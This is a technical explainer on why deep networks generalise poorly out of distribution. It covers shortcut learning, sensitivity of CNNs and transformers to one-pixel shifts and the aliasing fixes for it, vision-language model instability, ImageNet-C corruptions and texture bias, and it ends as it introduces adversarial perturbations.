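# Poor out-of-distribution generalisation in deep networks: viewpoint change, small perturbations, and interpolation versus extrapolation

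## What it means for a network to fail outside its training data

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give right answers on inputs from a different source than its training examples. Deep networks, the layered models behind most current image recognition, game playing and robot control, are often weak at it. A classifier that correctly names nearly every object in new, ordinary photographs can misidentify an object tipped on its side. A program that plays a video game well can lose when the background changes colour. Researchers study these failures under names including distribution shift, robustness and domain generalisation.

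### Training and the held-out test

A network is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one as a classifier, engineers collect pairs of an image x and a correct label y, and choose a loss L(f(x), y) that grows as the output gets worse. The training procedure then changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the average loss over all n examples:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

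This average is the *empirical risk*. The engineers' real goal is to lower the *true risk*, the expected loss over the whole distribution that produced the examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that with enough examples the empirical risk approaches the true risk, so lowering one lowers the other.

Training loss can overstate how well a network will do on new data, because the network can memorise its training examples. Engineers therefore shuffle the data and hold part of it back as a test set. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, and the test score is a fair estimate of how the network will do on more data of that kind.

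It is an estimate of nothing else. Tamang and colleagues call test data *in-distribution* when inputs and labels follow the same joint probability distribution as in training, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they do not. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the difference as an extra term. If P is the training distribution and Q the one the network meets afterwards, then

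risk under Q = risk under P + the price of moving from P to Q

and a held-out test measures only the risk under P.

Zhao also gives a short proof that training data alone cannot bound the extra term. Suppose some region of inputs, such as chairs photographed from below, never occurs in training but does occur later. Consider two worlds whose correct labels agree everywhere outside that region and are opposite inside it. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learner with only that data has to output the same network in both. For every chair seen from below, that network is wrong in at least one of them. That a chair keeps its label when seen from below is an assumption about the world, and a network reflects that assumption only if its design or data put it there. Training on very broad collections of data makes the uncovered region smaller, but Zhao thinks this sharpens the question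 instead of removing it, because the inputs met in use still differ from the training mixture.

A network *interpolates* when it predicts inside the region its training data cover and *extrapolates* when it predicts outside it, though researchers disagree about how to define that region.

### From an image to an answer or an action

A convolutional network (CNN) receives an image as a grid of numbers. Its first layer slides small filters, each a patch of weights a few pixels wide, over the grid and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter at every position. This produces a map of where each filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps, which lets them respond to larger and more complicated patterns. To save computation, many layers keep only every n-th response, where n is called the *stride*. At the end, many designs use global pooling, which sums or averages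 each map over all positions, and a last layer turns the results into one score per class. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that with a stride of one throughout, global pooling would make the scores the same wherever the object was in the image. The sampling theorem of signal processing explains why larger strides break this guarantee.

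A vision transformer starts by cutting the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design in which the network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a second learned list that marks the patch's position, and puts an extra "classification" item at the front of the sequence. In the self-attention layers that follow, each item is updated with information from all the others, weighted by learned measures of relevance. The network then computes its answer from the extra item. This design has far less knowledge about images built in than a CNN does. At the start of training, the position markers contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn all spatial relations from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues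 found that their models did worse than comparable CNNs when data were scarce, scoring a few percentage points lower after training on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. With 14 to 300 million training images, the transformers matched or beat the CNNs.

An agent that plays from pixels learns from a score rather than from labels. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program shrinks each screen of an Atari game to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Two convolutional layers, with strides of 4 and 2, and a layer of 256 units process the stack. For each available joystick action, the network estimates the points to come if the agent takes that action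 now and plays well afterwards, with later points counting for less. After a move, training pulls the estimate towards the points just won plus the (discounted) best estimate for the next screen. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, to explore. Another family of agents, which includes A3C, adjusts the choice of action directly instead of basing it on such estimates, as *Back to Basics* (2018) explains.

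DQN outperformed an expert human player on three of seven Atari games. Mnih and colleagues used one design for all seven, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well. The field also had little held-out testing at the time. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the older standard as scoring an agent in the same environment it had trained in, which cannot rule out memorisation.

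### What a network should ignore, and what it picks up instead

If a cup moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the label "cup" should stay the same, but a box drawn around the cup should move with it. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) uses this contrast between naming and locating to separate two properties. *Invariance* means that the output stays the same when the input changes, and *equivariance* means that the output changes in a matching way. Convolution without stride is equivariant to shifts, and pooling then turns this into invariance. Building either property into the architecture is much harder for other changes, such as rotating a solid object in space, and often nobody knows beforehand which properties a task needs.

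The alternative is to teach the network by example through *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the training images. For photographs, this usually involves cropping a square of random size and position each time an image is used. Over many rounds, the network receives the same dog at many positions and scales, always with the label "dog". Azulay and Weiss distinguish a system that gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy from one that does so only for patterns resembling its training images. Augmentation alone can be expected to produce only the second, weaker property.

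A network may also learn a rule that its makers never intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position. They call such a rule a *shortcut*: it works on in-distribution test data but fails on out-of-distribution data. The in-distribution test could not have revealed the shortcut, because a network that judged by shape would also have passed, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were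 smaller.

Their toy network had no sliding filters. A convolutional network, which has them, could not have taken this shortcut, but it could still take others. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's overall rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

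Zhao quantifies the problem by supposing that a misleading cue agrees with the correct label in a proportion p of cases, where p depends on the source of the data. A classifier that uses only this cue has accuracy p. If p is 0.95 in training and 0.10 afterwards, accuracy falls from 95% to 10%, far below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. If p is 0.95 in every training source, nothing in the training data shows that the cue is unreliable.

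### Kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers any difference at all between two sources of data, so it helps to know what has changed.

| What changes | Example | What the right answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry: position, pose or camera | A chair lies on its side; a robot's camera moves | The name stays; a location or a reaching movement must change to match |
| Pixel values | Sensor noise, blur, dimmer light | Stays the same |
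| Appearance, with the task unchanged | A game gets new colours or a new background | Stays the same |
| Rules of the task | Objects in a game move differently, or points come from something else | May change, even on an identical screen |

Statisticians make a coarser distinction. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a network trained on images of dogs on grass and later shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. When the relation between input and answer changes, Zhao calls it *concept shift*. Changing how a game looks is a covariate shift, and changing its rules is a concept shift. Each case has to be checked, because turning a photograph of a chair upside down doesn't change its label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9.

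For agents, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* lists four things that can vary: the starting state, the dynamics (how the world responds to an action), the way the state appears on screen, and the reward. Of the 55 test environments it catalogues, ten varied only the appearance, one varied only the dynamics, and none varied only the reward, largely because a simulator's graphics are easier to change than its engine. The type of change affects what an agent's failure in a game means. Most human players would cope easily with a change of colour, but an agent that does badly after the rules change may still be playing correctly by the old ones.

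Schott and colleagues add a useful distinction, separate from those in the table, between factors that never varied in training and new values of factors that did. Blur at test time may be a factor that never varied. An object larger than any in the training images is a new value of size, which did vary, so one might hope that the network had learned how size affects an image.

The measured failure rate also depends on how the change is chosen. Azulay and Weiss apply the same small shift to every image and count how often the answer changes, which estimates how well a network handles accidental shifts. An *adversarial* test instead searches, separately for each image, for a small change that makes the model fail. Geirhos and colleagues describe the resulting images as worst-case OOD data specific to one model. The two kinds of failure rate are easy to confuse and can differ greatly. Suppose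 each of 100 possible alterations has an independent 1% chance of changing the answer on a given image. An alteration chosen at random will change the answer 1% of the time, but trying all 100 will find one that does for about 63% of images.

### Measuring the drop

In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs of household objects into ten equally common classes. It classifies 900 of 1,000 objects correctly when they are photographed upright, and 630 when the same objects are photographed lying on their sides.

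Its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 63%, a drop of 27 *percentage points* and a *relative* drop of 27/90, or 30%. Errors have risen from 100 to 370, nearly four times as many. All of these figures are correct, so writers can report whichever suits them. A weaker classifier that falls from 60% to 42% has the same relative drop and loses only 18 points, but it is much less accurate on the tipped objects.

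The drop in accuracy is also a net figure, so it can understate how many answers change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compare the answers to the clean and altered versions of each image, and show that the drop equals the share of answers that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. In the invented case, 300 answers might have gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, for a net loss of 270. If another 40 went from one wrong name to a different wrong name, the classifier changed its answer on 370 of the 1,000 objects, or 37%. Confidence can also change while accuracy stays the same. Azulay and Weiss report both the chance that the top answer changes and the average change in the probability given to the original top answer, so that near-ties between two classes are not mistaken for large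 failures.

None of this shows that the network is at fault, because the altered pictures may simply be harder. Testing this requires a human baseline. If people name 96% of the upright objects and 94% of the tipped ones, the pictures still contain enough information to identify the objects, and the classifier's 27-point drop is its own failure. If people had fallen to 70% on the tipped objects, the pictures could have accounted for most of the classifier's drop. Geirhos and colleagues likewise require any OOD test to have a well-defined intended solution. White noise is out of distribution for a classifier trained on photographs, but it doesn't meet this requirement because it has no correct label.

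A small drop in accuracy does not show that a network is good, either. Random guessing among the ten classes scores about 10% on both sets, so its accuracy does not drop at all. This is one reason *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation* recommends reporting the gap between training and test performance alongside the test score, not instead of it.

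## Moving an image by one pixel

Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is about the smallest geometric change possible, and no viewer would notice it. Researchers long assumed that it would not affect convolutional networks either. Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s was a forerunner of today's CNNs, wrote that shifting a pattern did not affect the response of the final layer at all. Azulay and Weiss tested this on modern networks and found that, in the worst cases, a one-pixel shift changed the network's prediction for about 30% of images.

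### Four one-pixel tests

They used 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet and six ready-trained networks of four common designs (VGG16, ResNet50, InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121). These networks expect images of a particular size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs come in all sizes, so there is more than one way to make two inputs that differ by a pixel. Azulay and Weiss tried four:

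- *Crop.* Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to 224 by 224. Then move the square one pixel diagonally and do the same again.
- *Black surround.* Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels and place it somewhere in a black frame of 224 by 224. Then move it by one pixel.
- *Filled surround.* Do the same, but replace the black with colours blended from nearby pixels.
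- *Rescaling.* Leave the small photograph where it is and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

In the crop test, which is closest to ordinary training, the top predictions of VGG16 and DenseNet121 changed for 5% to 7% of the images. ResNet50's rate depended on the software package it came from, with 6% for one copy and 14% for another. With a black surround, the rates for these networks rose to between 11% and 29%. In that test, ResNet50's probability for its original prediction changed by about 9 percentage points on average, which is too much to attribute to near-ties between two classes.

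These rates are for accidental shifts, not adversarial ones. The networks had never trained on shrunken photographs in black frames, which Azulay and Weiss accept as a fair objection, but a network with built-in invariance to shifts would have passed the test anyway.

### Stride and the sampling theorem

Global pooling would cancel the effect of a shift if the layers kept every value, but a layer with a stride of two discards every second one. Suppose a filter responds only when its pattern is exactly in the centre of its window, so that its output map contains a single 1 among zeros. If the 1 falls on a position that the layer keeps, moving the image by one pixel shifts it to a position that the layer discards.

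The strides of successive layers multiply. InceptionResNetV2 reduces the image by a factor of 60 overall, so exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which make up one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Subsampling does no harm if the values a layer keeps are enough to reconstruct the ones it discards. Azulay and Weiss, borrowing a term from earlier work in signal processing, call such a map *shiftable*:

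r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here r(x) is the filter's response at position x, the xᵢ are the positions the layer keeps, and B is a fixed function that spreads each kept value over its surroundings. By the sampling theorem of Shannon and Nyquist, this is possible only when the layer samples at least twice as often as the fastest ripple in the map repeats. With a stride of two, every ripple must therefore take at least four positions to repeat. Subsampling turns any faster ripple into a false, slower one, an effect called *aliasing* that also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films.

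If a map is shiftable, global pooling gives the same result wherever the object is. The proof sums both sides of the definition over all positions x:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The inner sum, K, is the same for every kept position. The left-hand side is the total that a layer without stride would produce. A shift cannot change that total, so it cannot change the total over the kept positions either.

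This suggests blurring each map before subsampling it, since blurring removes fast ripples. That would be enough in a purely linear system, but CNNs also apply a nonlinear function between layers, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Azulay and Weiss illustrate the effect with a signal of seven numbers and a copy shifted by one place. They subtract 5 from each number before applying the ReLU, a *bias* of the kind networks learn.

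| Step | Signal | Shifted signal | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 in fourth place, 0 elsewhere | 1 in third place, 0 elsewhere | 1 and 1 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| ReLU: max(0, value − 5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 |

Blurring keeps the totals equal through subsampling, but the ReLU then makes them differ. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 instead of 1 in the last row, apparently forgetting to subtract the 5, but the totals differ either way.) The ReLU's sharp cut-off creates new high frequencies, which even a theoretically perfect blur does not prevent. Whether a layer is shiftable depends on the weights and biases it learns.

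Measurements inside trained networks fit this account. When Azulay and Weiss trained a classifier on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed its prediction less than 5% of the time. The rate was higher for deeper layers, which come after more strides and nonlinearities. They also trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for pictures at sizes it had not been trained on, and about as accurate (80%) as the same network with strides. Running a network without subsampling on large images takes too much computation.

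### Photographers' bias

The networks' architecture did not guarantee invariance to small shifts, and random cropping did not teach it, even though cropping makes a training image and its one-pixel shift equally likely to come up. The training loss only rewards invariance on the training images, which are all rather alike. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the photographs were close-ups with the face in the middle, a pattern they call *photographers' bias*. A network can bring its training loss to zero by becoming invariant only within that narrow range of positions and sizes.

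If so, sensitivity should grow as images get less typical. One test varied the size of the photograph inside its frame. At about 220 pixels, close to the usual training size, a one-pixel change altered the answer roughly 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, this rose to roughly 30% for the more modern networks. A second test used only crops, like the images the networks had trained on, and scored each by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. The chance that the answer changed was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical. The second result is stronger evidence because the artificial frames cannot explain it.

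More augmentation mostly extends the range of images on which a network's predictions are stable. On CIFAR-10, training a network on shrunken images in black frames made its predictions more stable on images of that kind, but Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that it had learned invariance in general.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how far accuracy falls when an adversary chooses how to rotate and shift the image. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, tried 775 combinations on each image, and counted the image as correct only if the network got all of them right. A ResNet-50 that was 76% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 63% after one random change and 31% in this worst case. Worst-case accuracy was 60% with shifts alone and 45% with rotations alone.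 It was lower still, at 15%, when a black margin kept the whole picture in view, so the loss of the image's corners does not explain the drop.

Training on random rotations and shifts of the same range barely raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, to 33%, and lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 76% to 66%. The network now did better on randomly rotated and shifted images (69%) than on untouched ones, as one would expect if it had mainly adapted to the transformed images.

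Engstrom and colleagues got better results from the same transformations by trying ten at random each time an image came up in training and training on the one with the highest loss. This gave a worst-case accuracy of 53% without lowering ordinary accuracy. Taking a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies of each test image raised the figure to 56%. On two smaller datasets, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that ordinary networks trained on hard cases, with an added penalty to encourage invariance, could beat networks specially designed to be invariant.

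### Repairing the architecture

Other researchers tried to reduce the aliasing itself. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, keeps the largest value in each small window. With windows of two and a stride of two, the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift by one place it becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, split this operation into taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, with a blur in between. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

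The same trick works for any layer with a stride. In ResNet50, it raised the chance that two random crops of an ImageNet photograph get the same answer from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, surprisingly, since blurring discards information. The heaviest blur added 12% to the running time of a small VGG network, whereas removing the strides would have multiplied the computation in its last block by 256. The usual training loss does not reward consistency, and consistency fell when Zhang let a network adjust the blur during training.

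The repair is partial, as expected from the seven-number example. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for small photographs in a frame, and up to 20% of the time for untypical crops. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) compared small and large shifts by placing 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white background and recording the networks' internal features. Blurring smoothed out the fluctuations in these features between neighbouring positions but did little to reduce the changes when an object moved across the whole frame. A linear classifier could still be used to identify whether the object was in the left or right half from the features of the blurred ResNet-50, with 99% accuracy.

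*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) describes *adaptive polyphase sampling*, which uses the input to choose which values to keep. A layer with a stride of two normally keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, whatever the input, but it could equally keep the second, fourth and sixth. The adaptive layer computes both options and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. In the table above, after the blur, the options for the first signal are 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum of squares 32) and 1, 6, 1 (38). For the shifted signal they are 1, 6, 1, 0 (38) and 4, 4, 0 (32). The layer keeps the option containing 1, 6, 1 both times, so the total after the ReLU is 1 for both signals. For an image, the layer chooses among four grids of values in the same way.

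Because the kept values are identical, no later nonlinearity can make them differ. Chaman and Dokmanić report that the network gives the same answer for 100% of shifted images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the property holds even before training. It requires *cyclic* shifts, in which pixels pushed out at one edge come back in at the opposite edge, and filters that wrap round in the same way. With ordinary edges, the method is no longer perfect but still does better than blurring.

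It also covers only whole-pixel shifts. An object in front of a camera can move by half a pixel too, and then neither grid contains the old values. In 2023, Hagay Michaeli, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry built an "alias-free" convolutional network to handle such shifts. Before each nonlinearity, the network interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid. It applies the nonlinearity there, filters out frequencies too high for the coarse grid, and returns to the coarse grid. The network replaces the ReLU, which can create arbitrarily high frequencies, with a polynomial. Squaring a signal at most doubles its highest frequency, so a finite grid can represent the result. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, list the network as having 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet and giving the same answer after every whole-pixel cyclic shift.

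Vision transformers need more changes because both their patches and their position embeddings make them sensitive to shifts. Cutting an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a one-pixel shift alters the contents of every patch. The position embeddings tie the network's computation to fixed locations. In 2023, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied adaptive sampling to transformers and reached practically 100% consistency under cyclic shifts, with accuracies of 77% to 80%.

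Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, also replaced the attention step. Their version multiplies pairs of feature maps position by position and sums the products over the whole image. A shift moves both maps together, so the sums don't change, and the network can use them as weights without breaking equivariance. They compared three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, on ImageNet. All shifts in this table are cyclic, and all figures except the hours are percentages.

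| Version | Accuracy | Same answer, whole-pixel shift | Same answer, half-pixel shift | Accuracy at worst shift of up to 6 pixels | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 |

The alias-free version falls just short of 100% because Michaeli and Soudry kept a standard nonlinearity. A polynomial one lowered accuracy too much. Their method adds no weights, but training takes seven times as long, largely because of the repeated resampling. That is a serious obstacle for anyone building a large model. Work on convolutional networks also continues. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) proposes another design meant to be invariant by construction.

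### Cyclic shifts and real camera movements

When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other, so no camera produces a cyclic shift. Shifman and Weiss imitated the camera's movement by resizing each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cropping squares of 224 by 224, one pixel apart. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which every possible crop showed the whole main object.

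Shifman and Weiss tested whether a one-pixel shift changes the network's class label. They also tested its effect on the list of numbers that the network computes before choosing a label, which many applications use directly, for example to search for similar pictures. They used this list to retrieve the most similar photograph from 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift led to a different one. For each measure, they report results for a random one-pixel shift and for the worst one an adversary could choose. The table gives the percentage of images affected. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are large models with very broad training data.

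| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Retrieved photo changes, random shift | Retrieved photo changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 54 |
| OpenCLIP | 6 | 15 | 18 | 43 |
| DINOv2 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 38 |
| Alias-free CNN (2023) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | under 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

An adversary who can shift an image by one pixel can change what DINOv2 retrieves for about 38% of images, but its label for only about 7%. All 1,300 retrieval candidates belong to the right class, and switching from one photograph of a golf ball to another is not an error if both are about equally similar to the query. Such switches do matter to someone building a search engine or a duplicate detector on these features. For classification, the label columns are the relevant ones, and there DINOv2 is clearly more stable than ResNet50.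 Scale has reduced the problem without removing it. The alias-free network never changes its answer under a whole-pixel cyclic shift, but it sometimes does here because new pixels enter at the edge.

The last row of the table shows a remedy that needs no retraining. Shifman and Weiss score every 140-by-140-pixel square in the image with a fixed formula and give the network only the highest-scoring square. The formula only has to pick the same square again after the image has moved, not find the object, and even a filter of random numbers does that well.

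They also prove a bound. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, then for an image of n by n pixels, squares of k by k, and shifts of up to Δ pixels,

chance that an adversary succeeds ≤ 1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, the fraction is 83/87. Along each axis, a square can occupy 87 places across all the one-pixel shifts, and 83 of them exist in every shifted copy. If the winning square is in one of those 83 places on both axes, every copy yields the same square. This happens at least 91% of the time. Real networks are consistent more often than this bound, since they often give the same answer for a different square. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4% with this method. The guarantee drops to 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels.

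DINOv2 looks robust to shifts on some measurements. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to label each part of a photograph by object type, and shifted the image cyclically. The usual score for overlap between predicted and true regions fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. Turning the images upside down cut it to 0.476. Individual changes can cancel out in an average like this, so the finding doesn't contradict the retrieval results. It does suggest that a layer trained on top of the features can learn to filter out much of their dependence on position.

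### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images in words, have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images cyclically left or right by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and recorded how often the answer changed. They used NaturalBench, which asks simple but deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photographs, and mostly switched off the models' random sampling. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 8% of the shifted images got a different answer from the original, and 19% of images had at least one shift that changed the answer. The corresponding rates were 7% and 17% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 4–8% and 11–24% for five smaller open models. Both commercial models are now several generations old, so these rates may not hold for their successors.

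Some of the changes were large. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from "yes" to "no" on whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies after a shift of two pixels, and its probability for the answer varied widely across other small shifts. On another benchmark, shifts changed the same model's answer at least once for 31% of counting questions, compared with 14% of questions about the overall scene.

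The failures are also concentrated in a minority of images. If each of the eight shifts had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about half of the images would be affected at least once, but only 19% were. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the affected images tend to be ones the model is unsure about even without the change. The model answered 79% of all questions correctly, compared with 88% of those where its answer stayed the same under every visual change they tried.

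## Noise, blur and worst-case changes to pixels

Unlike a shift, noise, blur and fog change pixel values without moving the objects in the picture. Some of these changes are accidental, caused for example by a cheap sensor or a wet lens. Others are computed by an adversary to make a particular network fail. Networks have trouble with both kinds, but training against one can do surprisingly little for the other.

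### Fifteen kinds of corruption

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for accidental changes. It applies 15 kinds of simulated damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. There are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects (contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and an "elastic" distortion that stretches or squeezes small regions). Researchers may train their networks on almost anything except these corruptions, because the test measures how well a network handles damage it was not trained on.

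Some corruptions hide more of the picture than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

where E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities. On Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rate averages 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80%, so it gets about 0.80 × 88.6 = 71% of the noisy photographs wrong. The last column of this table comes from the same calculation. All figures are percentages.

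| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | – | 23.9 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |

Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's error rate averages about 61%, and its mean corruption error is 76.7%. This is an improvement on AlexNet, but ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs, so a second measure subtracts each network's clean error rate before taking the ratio. For Gaussian noise this gives (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 104%, meaning that noise raises ResNet-50's error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. The average over all corruptions is 105%. By this measure, several years of better architectures had not improved robustness itself, although some larger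 networks did better, such as ResNeXt-101 at 80%.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

People also find noisy pictures harder to recognise, so *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet. Both sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. People and networks did about equally well on grey or recoloured pictures, but people did better on all the other distortions, by a wide margin for blur, rotation and uniform noise. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

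The obvious remedy, training on distorted pictures, works very well for the distortions used in training but can fail on similar ones. A ResNet-50 trained on a single distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. *Salt-and-pepper noise* turns some pixels black or white, while *uniform noise* adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but networks trained on one scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks did well on everything they had trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores over 70%.

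Training on one kind of noise can, however, help a great deal with others. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports on a ResNet-50 trained with *speckle noise*, which is stronger where the picture is brighter and is not among the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. Its corruption error fell from 80% to 51% on Gaussian noise, from 82% to 47% on shot noise, and from 83% to 55% on impulse noise, which is a coloured version of salt-and-pepper. The earlier result may differ partly because the pictures with uniform noise in that test were also grey and had only 30% of their normal contrast. The benefit of training with speckle noise hardly extended beyond noise. Corruption error stayed at 80% for zoom blur and 66% for fog, and fell only from 78% to 77% for motion blur.

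### Texture and shape

One possible reason for this fragility is that networks rely on fine surface detail, which noise and blur destroy first. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's surface texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 only 22.1%.

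Networks can use texture as a shortcut on ImageNet. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an object, still had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues removed this shortcut by repainting every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the shapes but makes the textures uninformative. On these pictures the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture 81% of the time and coped better with almost every distortion except blur, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 60%. Training on both kinds of picture brought this back to 75%, and further training on ordinary photographs alone raised it to 77%.

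It is less clear whether such networks are robust because they prefer shape. Training on both kinds of picture lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 77% to 69%, but training on photographs with added speckle noise, which has no obvious way of teaching shape, lowered it to 68%.

### Worst-case perturbations

An adversary usually has to respect a limit on the *max norm*, the largest change to any single value in the image:

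‖η‖∞ = max |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

Here η lists the change to each colour value of each pixel. When colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, a limit of ε = 8/255 allows each one to change by up to 8.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find a damaging change, the *fast gradient sign method*:

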